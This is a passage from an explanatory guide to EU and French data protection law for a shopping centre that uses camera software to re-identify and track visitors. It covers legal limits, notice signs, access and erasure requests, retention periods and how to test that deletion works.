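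On 11 July 2025 the CNIL published its position on cameras that estimate customers' ages in tobacco shops, according to the National Committee Against Smoking's *“Augmented” cameras in tobacco shops* (2025). Because the cameras can only estimate age, shopkeepers still have to check proof of age, so the scan adds little to a check the law already requires. The cameras also analyse every customer in view, including those who are plainly adults, and customers have no real way to object. The authority was also concerned that such devices would make constant monitoring seem normal. The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) describes the cameras as neither necessary nor proportionate. It also notes that in May 2025 the authority reminded retailers of the rules for analysis cameras at self-checkouts.

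For the shopping centre, the comparison with the existing check matters most. Deleting data quickly reduces the intrusion, but it doesn't make a system necessary if the operator still has to do the same work by other means.

### Event detection under the Olympic law

France passed a law of the kind the CNIL asks for. Article 10 of the law of 19 May 2023 on the Paris Olympic and Paralympic Games allowed the experimental use of automatic video analysis at large sporting, recreational and cultural events at particular risk of terrorism or serious harm to people. The software could look for eight things: abandoned objects, weapons, a person or vehicle moving against the flow, entry into a restricted area, a person on the ground, crowd movements, excessive crowding and fire.

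The law banned biometric processing, including face recognition, and automatic links to other databases. An alert could only draw an official's attention, and officials could not base a decision about an individual on it alone. Only police, fire and rescue services and the security services of two public transport operators, SNCF and RATP, could use the software, and each deployment needed authorisation from the state's local representative. The law and its decree removed the right to object, so the CNIL's argument did not prevent the software's use. The Paris police ran the first real test at a Depeche Mode concert in March 2024, according to the CNIL.

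The experiment was due to end on 31 March 2025 unless a new law extended it. The bill for the 2030 Winter Games included a two-year extension, which Allemand, Saulignac and colleagues (2025) tried to delete through *Amendement N° CL7* but failed. In July 2026 the lower house of parliament adopted a government amendment, the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement N°907* (2026), that would extend the experiment to the end of 2030. The amendment replaces the year 2027 in the existing law, so an earlier extension had apparently taken effect. It would also add buildings open to the public that a minister lists as particularly at risk, such as tourist sites. The amendment is part of a wider bill on public order and applies only if that bill becomes law with the clause intact.

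*Proposition de loi visant à améliorer la protection des commerçants* (Midy, 2026) is a bill to allow an experiment with automatic video analysis in shops and shopping centres particularly exposed to theft and assault. The version that the lower house sent to the Sénat, the upper house, limits the purpose to preventing theft and ends the experiment on 31 December 2027. In July 2026 a group of deputies proposed adding the same experiment to the public order bill, according to a text on the Assemblée nationale's site.

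Opponents point to the CNIL's assessment of Veesion, which sells software for spotting theft. According to an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the CNIL lacked convincing evidence of how much the software helps shopkeepers against theft. Opponents also say that software in the Olympic experiment sometimes mistook a pavement for a person on the ground.

Even if parliament passes the theft bill, the shopping centre should check its limits before relying on it. Software can flag a suspicious gesture without knowing where a visitor went before or afterwards, so a law that allows this detection may not allow tracking. The Olympic law, for example, permitted the detection of events but banned all biometric processing.

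### Impact assessments

A data protection impact assessment is a written analysis of risks that the controller completes before processing begins. Article 35 requires one whenever processing is likely to result in a high risk to people, which always includes large-scale systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area and large-scale processing of special category data. National authorities also publish lists of operations that need an assessment, and the EDPB expects many camera systems to require one. The shopping centre, with 40 cameras and 10,000 visitors a day, needs one whether or not its vectors are biometric.

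Article 35(7) sets the minimum contents:

| Required content | What the shopping centre would record |
|---|---|
| The processing, its purposes and any legitimate interest | Cameras, vectors, hosting and access, with counting and theft as separate purposes |
| Necessity and proportionality | Why sampling at the doors, or a search run only after a theft, would not be enough |
| Risks to the people concerned | Wrongly stopped visitors, monitoring of staff, tracks past the clinic door, a stolen gallery |
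| Measures against those risks | Excluded cameras, deletion times, search logs, accuracy tests in the building |

The controller must seek the advice of its data protection officer, if it has one, and where appropriate the views of the people concerned. If a high risk would remain despite the planned measures, it must consult the data protection authority before starting.

Consent doesn't remove the need for a sound assessment. In November 2025 the AEPD fined Aena, which runs Spain's main airports, €10,043,002 for breaching Article 35 with a face recognition system that passengers could choose to use instead of showing their documents. Aena had carried out assessments, but the AEPD considered that they did not properly show the system was necessary and proportionate.

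The controller also has to review the assessment when the risk changes. Replacing the matching network could change the risk, particularly if the new network can recognise visitors after they change clothes.

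## Giving notice and answering requests from the people filmed

Visitors learn about the shopping centre's tracking mainly from the sign at the door, the information sheet it refers to, and the answer they get if they ask for their data, since few will read the impact assessment.

### The sign and the information sheet

Article 13 of the GDPR requires more information than people can read as they enter a building, so the EDPB accepts notice in two layers. The first is a warning sign at about eye level, which people must be able to see before they enter the filmed area. It gives the purposes of the processing, the controller's identity, people's rights, the greatest impacts on them, and where to read more. The second is a sheet with everything in Article 13, including the legal basis, the recipients, the storage period and the right to complain to the data protection authority.

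The sign doesn't have to show where each camera is, but visitors must be able to judge which area the cameras cover, so that they can avoid it or behave differently. A visitor can avoid an ordinary camera by staying out of its corridor, but tracking software would only have a gap in the visitor's track and resume it at the next camera, so the sign should name the whole area in which the software matches people. The centre needs a sign at every entrance, including the lift from the car park.

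Visitors should also be able to read the sheet without entering the filmed area, and on paper as well as online. If a shop films its till, keeping the sheet at the cashier, as in the EDPB's example, would make visitors enter the filmed area to read it. A QR code on the sign and a box of leaflets next to it would solve this. Staff need a separate written notice before the system starts, because the centre may use their records differently.

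### When the information is due

The Court of Justice answered this question on 18 December 2025 in *Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (C-422/24). Stockholm's public transport company had given its ticket inspectors body cameras, which recorded images and sound throughout their shifts (Pingen, *ECJ Clarifies GDPR Information Duties for Body Cameras in Public Transport*, 2026). The cameras overwrote each recording after one minute unless someone saved it (A&O Shearman, *CJEU delivers preliminary ruling on obligation to provide information*, 2026).

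The Swedish data protection authority fined the company, partly for telling passengers too little. The company replied that it had collected the data indirectly. Article 13 covers data collected from the person and requires the controller to inform them at the moment of collection. Article 14 covers data from other sources. It gives the controller up to a month to inform people, and excuses it from doing so if that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort.

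The Court held that Article 13 applies and Article 14 does not, according to the operative part in the Official Journal's *Case C-422/24, Storstockholms Lokaltrafik* (2026). According to the CJEU's *GDPR* (2025), the press release on the judgment, observing someone counts as direct collection even if the person does nothing and doesn't know about it. The company therefore had to give passengers certain information immediately, but it could put the most important points on a sign and the rest in an easily accessible place. The Court left the dispute over the fine to the Swedish court.

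The ruling mentions only ticket inspectors' body cameras, but its reasoning about observation applies equally to fixed cameras, and the EDPB had already placed cameras under Article 13 in 2020. *Cameras just became a transparency problem*, a commentary by the law firm eh.at, also reads the judgment as covering a broad range of camera systems and ruling out the exceptions in Article 14. The shopping centre therefore can't avoid giving notice by arguing that informing 10,000 visitors a day is too much work. Deleting the recordings quickly doesn't exempt it either, since Article 13 applied in the Stockholm case even though most recordings were kept for only a minute.

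Article 14 could still apply to the analytics vendor. If the vendor copies cropped images from the centre's gallery to train its own products, it obtains the data from the centre rather than from the visitors. It might then claim that contacting each visitor would take disproportionate effort, but it would have to protect their interests in other ways, such as publishing the information Article 14 requires.

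### What tracking adds to the sign

A visitor can't learn from a camera symbol that software will compare her build and coat at 40 places. The EDPB wants the sign to include anything that "could surprise" people, such as the storage period or transfers to third parties, particularly outside the EU. It doesn't list tracking, which would probably surprise more visitors than a storage period would. The Board adds that when a sign has nothing about storage or transfers, people should be able to trust that the cameras only show live pictures. By that standard, a camera symbol alone is misleading in any building that stores vectors.

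For a system like the centre's, the sign should therefore add:

- that software recognises people again and links their movements between cameras
- which features it uses, such as build and clothing
- each purpose, since visitors who expect a search for thieves may not expect visitor counting
- how long the operator keeps the tracking data, if this differs from the video
- the vendor, if it receives the data, and the country if that is outside the EU

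The sign needs a separate line on the right to object. Article 21(4) requires a controller to bring this right to people's attention explicitly, and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with them, which for most visitors is the sign. The EDPB's model sign, a non-binding suggestion, names only the rights of access and erasure.

### A sample sign and information sheet

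The company names and storage periods below are invented. A sign for the centre could read:

> **Software tracks visitors through this building**
>
> Our 40 cameras record video. Software recognises you by your build and clothing and links your movements between cameras on all floors.
>
> **Why:** to count visitors, and to find suspects after a shop reports a theft.
>
> **Who:** Example Centre Ltd. Example Analytics Ltd runs the software for us.
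>
> **How long:** we delete tracking data after 24 hours and video after 3 days.
>
> **Your rights:** you can ask for a copy of your data or ask us to delete it.
>
> **You can object to the tracking.**
>
> **More information:** scan the code, take a leaflet here, or call our free number.

The sheet repeats this and fills in the rest. Its entry on tracking could read:

| Subject | Text |
|---|---|
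| What we record | The software turns pictures of you into lists of 512 numbers and compares them between cameras. It stores which cameras filmed you and when. It does not look up your name, but our guards can find you in the video. |
| Legal basis | Our legitimate interest in knowing how many people visit, and our and our tenants' legitimate interest in preventing theft (Article 6(1)(f) GDPR). |
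| Who receives the data | Example Analytics Ltd, Dublin, stores the data on our instructions and may not use them for its own products. We give recordings to the police where the law allows it. |
| How long we keep them | 24 hours for cropped pictures, numbers and tracks, including the vendor's copies. 3 days for video. If a shop reports a theft, we keep the relevant recordings until the case ends. |
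| Your rights | You can ask us for a copy of your data, or to correct, delete or restrict them. You can object for reasons that concern your situation. You can complain to the data protection authority. |
| How to ask | Come to the information desk, write to us or call our free number. Tell us the day, the hour and the door you used. We delete your track after 24 hours, so please ask before then. |

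The contact details of the centre and its data protection officer belong at the top of the sheet. If operators want the sign to mention face recognition, "we run no separate face recognition" is safer than "no face recognition", because a whole-body vector can contain some facial information.

If the centre's vectors are biometric data, the sheet would also have to name the exception in Article 9 on which the centre relies.

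### Keeping the sign up to date

A software update can turn ordinary cameras into a tracking system. On 6 October, the AEPD (2026) issued warnings to two town councils about planned camera projects that neither had started. One project includes a search for people by clothing, hair, sex or age group, or from a photograph. The AEPD wants authorities to build in data protection before they buy or configure such a system.

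Under Article 13(3), a controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must inform people first. If a centre buys matching software in June, it can't easily inform the people in May's recordings, who have already left. The practical solution is to put up a new sign first and run the software only on video recorded after that.

Spanish fines for poor notices are often small. *1.200 Euro Bußgeld gegen COFAMA XXI* (Holzhofer, 2026), an entry in a German database of GDPR fines, records a €1,200 penalty for an outdated camera sign at a petrol station. The AEPD fined a guesthouse €240 for inadequate information and a camera that also recorded sound (Enforcement Tracker, *Posada del León de Oro*, 2026). A car rental firm paid €3,600 for a breach of Article 13 and cameras that covered too much ground (Enforcement Tracker, *RISING SUN CAR RENTAL S..L*, 2025). Only the petrol station case appears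 to concern the sign alone.

### Calling the data anonymous

An operator that can still single visitors out breaches Article 5 if its sign reads "anonymous visitor analysis", even if the rest of the system is lawful. The article requires transparent processing, and the word "anonymous" gives visitors false information about what the operator holds. It also leads them to conclude that they have no data to ask for, although Article 12(2) obliges the operator to make it easier for them to use their rights.

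A Spanish case about a different fault in a camera notice supports this second point. EDPB's *The Spanish DPA fined Securitas Direct 100 000 EUR*, published in September 2026, summarises the February 2023 decision. The security company's notices directed people to a chargeable phone number if they wanted to see their data or object. The AEPD found a breach of Article 12(2), fined the company €100,000 and gave it 12 months to replace the notices. Securitas Direct also offered free channels on its website, but these didn't remedy the breach because the notices sent people to the paid number. By the same reasoning, an accurate web page wouldn't make up for the word "anonymous" on the centre's sign.

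The centre may still state on its sign that it publishes only anonymous totals, if the totals really are anonymous and the sign also explains that the software tracks individuals to produce them.

### A visitor asks for her track

Suppose a visitor writes on Tuesday morning to ask for all data about her visit on Monday afternoon. Article 15 entitles her to know whether the centre processes her data, to receive a copy, and to learn the purposes, recipients and storage period. The centre has one month to answer, or up to three if the request is complex, and normally may not charge her. But her track will be deleted on Tuesday afternoon, so the centre has to find and save it before then.

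In the EDPB's example of a shopping mall with 30,000 visitors a day, a person requesting footage of herself should specify when she passed the entrance to within about an hour. The controller should tell people beforehand what details it needs. A visitor might say, for example, that she came in by the north door between 14:00 and 15:00, wearing a green coat.

A guard can find her by opening the video from the north door, looking for the green coat and clicking on that sighting to bring up her track. The guard could instead compute a vector from a photo she sends and search the gallery with it. If she stayed no more than an hour, the photo search has to cover 14:00 to 16:00, or about 13,300 tracklets. At the false-match rate of one in 10,000 assumed earlier, it would return on average 1.3 strangers' tracklets along with her own 8. It would also compare her with everyone else who was there,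 and her consent covers only herself. Searching the video by time is therefore the better first choice.

The centre has to make sure that the applicant is the person in the video, because someone could send a photo of a former partner and ask where "I" went on Monday. It could, for example, ask the applicant to come to the desk with an identity document. It should not keep a copy of the document or the photo afterwards.

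The guard should watch the video for each tracklet before releasing anything. If the software has confused two visitors and the centre sends the wrong track, disclosing a stranger's movements is a personal data breach. The centre would normally have to report it to the data protection authority within 72 hours, unless a risk to the stranger is unlikely. If the software has added a stranger's visit to the clinic to the requester's track, the centre should leave out those sightings, tell her about the error without describing them, and correct the record.

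Her 8 tracklets of about 30 seconds each add up to about four minutes of video, or 60 MB at the centre's bit rate, and other people will appear in most of it. The EDPB expects the controller to mask or blur them, and warns against using other people's rights as an excuse to refuse legitimate requests. The centre should blur whole bodies, because software can still match people whose faces are hidden.

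**Sending the answer.** The copy should contain the video clips, the cropped pictures and a list of places and times in plain words, with "outside the shoe shop" instead of "camera 17". The vectors are also her data, but most people can't interpret 512 numbers without an explanation, so the centre should explain what the vectors are for.

### Requests that arrive late, and refusals

If the visitor asks for her footage a week later, the centre has none to send her. The EDPB accepts that a controller which automatically deletes footage after two days can't supply it later, and only has to tell the person so. This answer is correct only if every copy is gone, including backups, cropped images in a separate store and anything the vendor took.

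Footage may be deleted while a request for it is waiting. In a document from the AEPD, a man describes asking on 5 November 2022 for footage from 2 to 5 November. The company answered five days later, but it kept recordings for only 24 to 48 hours. After the AEPD closed his complaint, he appealed in April 2023, arguing that the delay had obstructed his rights. His argument has force, because a controller has a month to answer and this footage lasted two days at most. A controller that leaves a request unopened until the footage is gone is hardly helping people use their rights.

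People often ask for footage because something happened to them. *90.000 Euro Bußgeld gegen ACVIL APARCAMIENTOS* (Holzhofer, 2026) reports a €90,000 fine in Spain, dated 9 July 2026, against a car park company that gave no access to video after damage in its car park. In an earlier case, Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) sided with a driver whom a car park had refused footage, according to *Can you request recorded images of a parking lot*, an article by the law firm Letslaw.

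The fines for obstructing access, €90,000 and €100,000, are far higher than those for poor signs. The companies' sizes may explain part of the difference, but mishandling a request still seems likely to cost a building operator more than putting up poor signs.

The right of access covers a driver's own data, so if another car dents her door in a car park, it doesn't cover that car's number plate, which is someone else's data. If she needs the footage for a legal claim, she can ask the car park under Article 18 to keep it instead of deleting it. Her insurer or the police can then ask for the unblurred version, and the car park needs a legal basis for handing it over.

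The Court of Justice has also allowed controllers to refuse abusive access requests. *Cyber monday flash*, a newsletter from the law firm ECIJA, describes *Brillen Rottler* (C-526/24), a judgment of 19 March 2026 on whether even a first request can be abusive. Under Article 12(5), the controller must show that a request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. A visitor's single request for tracking data from one afternoon is unlikely to be either.

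### When the operator can't find the person

Some operators keep tracks but no images. If the centre deleted all images immediately and kept only numbered lists of places and times for 24 hours, a guard could no longer find a person by looking for a green coat.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller whose purposes don't require it to identify people need not collect more information just to comply with the regulation. If it can demonstrate that it can't identify the person making a request, it must tell them so where possible, and the rights to access, correction, erasure, restriction and portability don't apply. They apply again if the person supplies information that makes identification possible. Under Article 12(2), the controller may not refuse a request unless it demonstrates that it can't identify the person.

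In the version of the centre that keeps no pictures, 10,000 visitors arrive over 12 hours, or about 14 a minute. If its four doors are equally busy, three or four people come through each one every minute. If a visitor gives only her door and minute of arrival, several tracks could be hers, and the centre can't send her any of them. If she adds that she paid in the shoe shop at 14:20 and left by the car park at 14:55, perhaps only one track fits. The centre has to ask for such details before refusing her request. If no single track fits, the EDPB expects the centre to tell her which area it monitored and which cameras were running.

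Operators with a photo search will find it hard to rely on Article 11. If a centre's guards can find a suspect from a picture, the centre can't credibly claim that it is unable to find a visitor who sends one. It could still decline to run the search to protect the other people whose images it covers, but then it must offer another way to find the visitor, such as by the time they came and the door they used. An operator that relies on Article 11 also concedes that the data are personal.

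### Requests to delete

A visitor can ask the centre to erase her data under Article 17 if it no longer needs the data, if the processing is unlawful, or if she has successfully objected. In the EDPB's example, a convenience store films its outside wall because of vandalism, and a passer-by asks it to erase his data. Nobody damaged the wall while he walked past, so the store has no overriding interest in keeping that footage and must delete it without undue delay, within a month at most.

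Most of the centre's visitors are like the passer-by, since no shop reported a theft connected with them. To delete a visitor's records, the centre has to find her in the data, with the same risk of picking the wrong person, and then remove her vectors, cropped images, track and video. It must also pass the request on to the vendor and anyone else who received the data, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If she wants both a copy and deletion, the centre must provide the copy first.

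The EDPB counts video as erased if the controller irreversibly blurs the picture, but blurring does not remove other records. A centre that blurs a visitor in the video but keeps her 8 vectors has not erased her data, because the software can still match those vectors to a photo of her from the same day.

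## Setting and enforcing retention periods

The GDPR sets no fixed retention period for camera data, whereas some US state laws limit how many years biometric data can be kept. Under the GDPR's storage limitation principle in Article 5(1)(e), the retention period depends on the purpose of the data, so the shopping centre has to set a period for each kind of record and be able to justify it.

A single purpose can require different retention periods for different data. To count the day's visitors, the centre needs a vector only until it has compared it with later sightings of the same person. It needs the track until it has added that visitor to the daily total, and the total for as long as it compares one year with another. Finding thieves may justify keeping video for longer, but it doesn't justify keeping the vectors that the centre made for counting any longer.

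In 2025, 32 data protection authorities examined how controllers handle erasure, and 764 controllers answered their questions. The EDPB's *2025 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2026) describes one controller that couldn't tell which retention period belonged to which processing operation and applied the longest to all of them. Other controllers kept what the report calls a "data deletion matrix", a table that lists each type of data with its legal basis and retention period.

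### Ordinary footage

Under the EDPB's guidelines on video devices, most footage should be deleted after a few days, ideally automatically, because people usually notice damage within a day or two. The guidelines set no maximum period, but the longer the period, especially beyond 72 hours, the more justification the controller has to give. A small shop whose owner would notice vandalism the same day needs to keep footage for only 24 hours, or somewhat longer if it closes for weekends and holidays. If the owner finds damage, he may keep the relevant footage longer to take legal action.

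The centre can work out its own retention period from its incident records. Suppose its tenants reported 156 thefts last year, 147 within two days and 5 more on the third day. Keeping video for three days would have covered 152 thefts. The other four hardly justify storing every visitor's movements for a month. A short period only works if someone looks at the footage before it is deleted, so the EDPB suggests naming a person in advance to check and secure it.

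French law requires anyone who runs ordinary security cameras in a place open to the public to get an authorisation from the prefect, the state's local representative. According to the CNIL's *La vidéoprotection « classique »* (2024), the authorisation sets a storage period of no more than one month, after which the system must erase the data automatically. The operator has to justify the period it asks for. The Code de la sécurité intérieure's *Article L252-5* makes an exception for criminal investigations and allows the prefect to set a minimum period. The GDPR still applies within the one-month limit, and French advice to shopkeepers is that a few days are normally enough to check an incident and start proceedings.

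Other member states have their own rules, which an operator should check before setting a retention period. Spain covers camera footage in Article 22 of its data protection act, *Ley Orgánica 3/2018, de 5 de diciembre, de Protección de Datos Personales* (BOE, 2018). In Italy and Germany, the operator should check both the statute and the data protection authorities' current guidance.

### Why footage limits don't settle the period for vectors

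A guard needs video to see what happened. Vectors help the guard find the suspect on other cameras, and the centre can recompute them from the video once a shop reports a theft. The time tenants take to notice a theft is therefore a reason to keep video but not vectors.

Storing vectors for three days is also much more intrusive than storing video for the same period. The centre's 40 cameras record 1,440 hours of video in three opening days, and nobody will watch it all to trace one visitor. With vectors, software can take seconds to rank every sighting from those days by similarity to that visitor.

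Under French law, according to the CNIL, an ordinary security camera system may record images without sound, the day and time, and the place. The list does not include vectors, and the CNIL says such systems may not use image analysis algorithms or face recognition. A permit to keep footage for a month therefore does not allow vectors to be kept for a month.

A French centre probably can't compute vectors from stored footage after a theft either. Midy (2026) explains in *Rapport sur la proposition de loi*, the committee report on the bill about cameras in shops, that software may analyse recorded images in a criminal investigation, in response to a judicial request. That leaves the search to the investigators. The committee's version of the bill wouldn't change this, because it allowed only live analysis. Midy told the committee that the software would keep no images.

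Regulators have given some guidance on keeping templates but have not set a number of hours. The EDPB's rule that a system must delete its comparison template as soon as it has a result suits a gate with face recognition. The controller may keep an enrolled template only while the purpose lasts, and may not archive it. In tracking, nobody enrols, and the vector from one camera serves as the stored template for the next. If the centre deleted each vector after its first comparison, it would lose the visitor at the second camera. The closest equivalent is to delete the vectors when the visitor leaves, since no later comparison can serve the purpose.

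The Board also wants controllers to delete raw data such as face images and gait recordings. It thinks a database of raw data, which would include the centre's cropped images, may pose a bigger threat than a database of templates. If a controller must keep such data, the Board suggests adding noise, such as a watermark, that prevents software from extracting a template. This guidance concerns biometric data, so it covers the centre directly only if the centre's vectors are biometric, but storage limitation applies either way.

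### Where the templates are and who holds the key

The most detailed statement on storing templates concerns airports. In February 2024 the CNIL asked the EDPB whether airports and airlines could use face recognition to speed up security checks, baggage drop-off, boarding and access to lounges. The EDPB's *Opinion 11/2024 on the use of facial recognition* (2024) compares four designs, all for passengers who have agreed to take part. It covers storage limitation, security and Article 25, which requires data protection by design and by default, but not whether the passengers' consent is valid.

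| Where the template is | Who holds the key | What the system compares a face with | Storage period | The Board's view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the passenger's phone or on paper | The passenger holds the template itself | That passenger's template | For example, until the passport expires | Can comply, with safeguards |
| Central database at the airport | The passenger | That passenger's template | For example, one year after the last flight | Can comply, with safeguards and a justified period |
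| Central database at the airport | The airport operator | Templates of passengers expected over several days | Typically 48 hours | Can't comply |
| Airline's cloud storage | The airline or its cloud provider | Templates of up to all the airline's customers | As long as the customer has an account | Can't comply |

The design with a 48-hour limit fails, while one that might keep templates for a year or more can pass. The Board agreed that the 48-hour limit significantly reduces the risk from a data breach, but called the storage period "not a decisive factor" for the design as a whole because the controller can change it. That reason is weak on its own, since an operator can also change who holds the keys. The Board's stronger reasons were that a single theft from a central database could expose many people at once, and that passengers have no direct control over a template the operator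 can decrypt. It also found that airports could get a similar result with templates on passengers' phones or without biometrics, and that the benefit of slightly faster checks was minor.

The retention period still matters within each design. For the database with passenger-held keys, the Board found no justification in the CNIL's request for keeping a template for a year after the last flight. It recommended the shortest possible period and wanted passengers to be able to choose a shorter one. It also found no sufficient reason for an airline to keep templates for the life of an account.

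The centre's gallery most resembles the design with a 48-hour limit, because it is stored centrally, the operator can read it, and the software compares each person with thousands of others. The centre can't let visitors hold the key, because the system recognises people who do nothing to take part. If the vectors are biometric data, cutting the period from 48 hours to four would probably not answer the Board's objections, especially since the centre's visitors haven't agreed.

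Some differences favour the centre. The opinion covers only passenger flow at airports, and preventing theft is a weightier aim than saving a minute at boarding. Stolen body vectors also lose their value much sooner than stolen face templates. These differences may help the centre's case for security purposes, but they do little for visitor statistics, where the benefit is also modest.

### A schedule for the shopping centre

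The schedule below assumes that the centre has a legal basis for tracking and that its cinema has no cameras, so a visitor there can be out of sight for about three hours.

| Record | Period | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Video | 3 days | Covers nearly all theft reports |
| Cropped images | Until the software has made the vector, a few minutes at most | The network needs the picture only once, and guards can check a match in the video |
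| Feature vectors | 4 hours | Allows the software to recognise a visitor who has seen a film |
| Tracks | 24 hours | The centre computes the daily total overnight and checks it in the morning |
| Counts | 5 years, if they are truly anonymous | Tenants and the centre compare years |
| Incident clips | Until the case ends, with a review every 3 months | Evidence for the police, an insurer or a court |
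| Logs of searches and access | 1 year | Misuse by staff may come to light late |
| Backups | None of video, crops, vectors or tracks; 30 days for settings, counts and logs | The gallery refills by itself after a failure |

The same retention periods apply to the vendor's copies. The sample information sheet gave a single 24-hour period for crops, vectors and tracks, so the centre would have to replace that entry with the separate periods.

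The cinema justifies keeping the tracking data for at most four hours. A centre without a cinema would have to base its retention period on the next longest gap in its camera coverage, perhaps a restaurant, which might give 90 minutes. If only the door cameras count people, 15 minutes is enough.

Deleting the vectors early offers less protection while the video exists, because anyone with the matching software can compute them again from the recordings. For those three days, protection depends on what the software lets staff do. The centre should configure it to process stored video only after a guard enters an incident number, and only for the cameras and hours concerned. According to the EDPB, controllers must switch off functions they don't need, and unrestricted searching of old footage is one of them.

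A log should record who searched, when and why, but it shouldn't contain the visitor's picture, vector or track. The EDPB's airport opinion similarly rules out checkpoint logs that contain templates. French law requires an entry for every viewing, disclosure or deletion of security footage. Each entry must include the user's identifier, the time and the reason, and operators may keep it for up to three years. With 30 days of backups, the centre's own logs would last up to 13 months.

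### What a shorter period does to a search

The expected number of false matches in one search is the size of the gallery multiplied by the false match rate. The centre adds about 6,700 vectors to the gallery per opening hour. The table uses the earlier assumption of one wrong match per 10,000 strangers and assumes that all 8 of the visitor's tracklets are in the gallery.

| Vectors expire after | Vectors in the gallery | False matches per search | Share of results that show the right person |
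|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 26,700 | 2.7 | 75% |
| 24 hours | 80,000 | 8 | 50% |
| 3 days | 240,000 | 24 | 25% |
| 30 days | 2.4 million | 240 | 3% |

If the true rate were one in 100,000, all the false match figures would be a tenth as large, but a search of 30 days of data would still return 90 times as many strangers as a search of four hours. A four-hour retention period also leaves the gallery empty four hours after closing time.

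Even four hours of data is too much for the software to search when joining tracks automatically by appearance alone. A visitor who has just arrived has no earlier sightings, so any match is false, and the chance of at least one in a gallery of 26,700 vectors is 1 − e^(−2.7), or about 93%. The software should first compare a new sighting with those from neighbouring cameras in the last few minutes. With 500 vectors to compare, the chance of a false match falls to about 5%. The software should search all four hours only in special cases, such as when someone comes out of the cinema.

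The centre could also base deletion on departure, with the software deleting a person's vectors 15 minutes after an exit camera sees them leave. With 830 people inside, each halfway through their visit on average, the gallery would hold about 3,300 of their vectors, plus 1,700 from people who had just left. Searching these 5,000 vectors would produce an average of half a false match. The exit cameras will miss some people, so the centre would still need the four-hour limit as a backstop.

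Data may be kept longer than the retention period set in the software. In Intel's product, for example, an expired vector may stay searchable until the next purge. If the purge runs once a day, a vector with a four-hour limit can last up to 28 hours. A database that can only delete whole daily files can't enforce a four-hour limit.

### How deletion fails

Backups are the most common problem. Half of the authorities that reported on the 2025 investigation had concerns about them, according to the EDPB. Many controllers had no procedure for backups and waited until a new copy overwrote the old one. The Board accepts that altering a backup isn't always advisable, since an organisation needs an intact copy after a ransomware attack. But the controller should then keep a list of erasure requests and carry them out again on the restored system. The same applies to expired records. If a technician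 restores Monday's database on Friday, records that expired during the week return, and the purge has to run before anyone can search them. Restoring a backup on a separate machine and checking the oldest timestamp shows whether the purge has worked. The Board has not yet explained what deletion "without undue delay" means for backups.

Copies held by the vendor are harder for the centre to see. Even when the gallery is empty, the vendor may still hold vectors on a support engineer's laptop, a test server or a machine it has taken out of service, as investigators found in the case of the Canadian mall owner Cadillac Fairview. Article 28 of the GDPR requires the contract to have the vendor delete or return the data when the service ends. The centre should also ask for a list of everywhere the vendor stores data, including copies made for fault reports. An old vector in a support ticket suggests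 that the vendor deletes data only from its main database.

If the vendor trains a network on the centre's vectors or pictures, deleting them later doesn't undo the training. The EDPB's airport opinion tells controllers to prevent such reuse, and the committee's version of the French bill forbade using the images as training data. If the vendor has reused the data, camera numbers or dates from the centre would appear in its list of training files. An update that improves accuracy only in this building is a reason to ask for the list.

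Sometimes a track is deleted on time, but information from it has already been copied into another system. Suppose the marketing department matches tracks with till receipts and adds "12 minutes in the shoe shop" to a customer's loyalty account. The track expires after 24 hours, but the note remains under the customer's name for years. To find such copies, the centre can search its customer database for track numbers and for fields that only cameras could have filled, such as time spent at a shelf.

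Badge logs can identify staff even if nobody has copied anything. If a cleaner's badge opened the service door at 06:02 and a track starts there at the same time, anyone with both records can tell whose track it is. The committee's version of the French bill barred the software from making automated links with other personal data. Elsewhere the centre has to impose that rule itself, and it should check which accounts can read both databases.

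Incident holds fail more slowly, as guards save footage after thefts and nobody deletes it when the cases go nowhere. Suppose guards save one hour from all 40 cameras for each of the 156 thefts in a year. If visitors stay an hour, each saved hour covers about 1,700 visits. After a year, the saved footage would fill 5.6 TB and cover about 260,000 visits, nearly all by people who had nothing to do with a theft. The suspect's 8 tracklets from one theft take up about 60 MB. The centre should therefore save only the relevant clips, give each hold a case number and a responsible person, and have the software prompt that person every three months to confirm whether the case is still open. A hold with no case number, or in the name of someone who has left the company, shows that nobody is reviewing the list.

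### Testing deletion with a planted visitor

The EDPB recommends that controllers verify erasure and be able to demonstrate it. A member of staff can walk through the centre as a visitor, and the centre can later check that their data has been erased. Because employees may find it hard to refuse, the centre should ask for a volunteer or use someone from outside.

1. The volunteer walks past eight cameras at noted times, pays in one shop with a test loyalty card, and has a photograph taken in the same clothes.
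2. Within an hour, a guard searches the gallery with the photograph. If the search doesn't find the volunteer at the noted places, it can't prove later that the records have gone, so the centre has to fix the search or repeat the walk.
3. The data protection officer exports the volunteer's vectors and keeps them in a separate, locked file. An exact copy scores 1 against the original, so a search with a threshold of 0.999 finds copies and almost no strangers.
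4. After four hours and the next purge, a technician searches for the exported vectors in the database itself, since the guards' screen may hide expired entries that still exist. The technician also looks for the cropped images.
5. After 24 hours the technician looks for the track, and after three days for the video. The loyalty account should contain the purchase and nothing from the cameras.
6. The technician restores the latest backup on an isolated machine and runs the same search there. The vendor does so on its own storage, including test servers and training data, and confirms the result in writing.

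The photograph remains useful throughout because searching with the exported vectors can't find copies that the vendor has made with a different network. At the assumed error rate, however, a photo search of a working gallery will return two or three strangers, so the guard has to check the results for the cameras and times noted for the volunteer rather than expect an empty list.

The centre should also put one test clip under an incident hold with a review date a week away. If no reminder arrives, the reminders for real holds probably don't work either.

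Checking one volunteer's vectors will reveal a purge that has stopped, but is unlikely to reveal one that misses a few records at random. If the purge skips 1% of vectors, the chance that it skips at least one of the volunteer's eight is only about 8%. A daily query for the oldest record in each store will show whether the purge has missed any. Counting the vectors is another check, because a gallery with a four-hour limit and an hourly purge should never hold many more than 33,000 on an average day.

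The planted visitor's exported vectors and photograph are personal data, so the data protection officer deletes them after the last check. The centre can keep the test report, which needs to list only the dates, the data stores searched and the results. It should repeat the test after every software update or change of vendor, because either may reset the deletion settings or add a new place where records accumulate. When the centre replaces the system, it should check the old cameras and servers one last time, because the EDPB's guidelines require controllers to delete data that have no further use at the end of a biometric device's life.

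## Anonymising tracking records and testing the result

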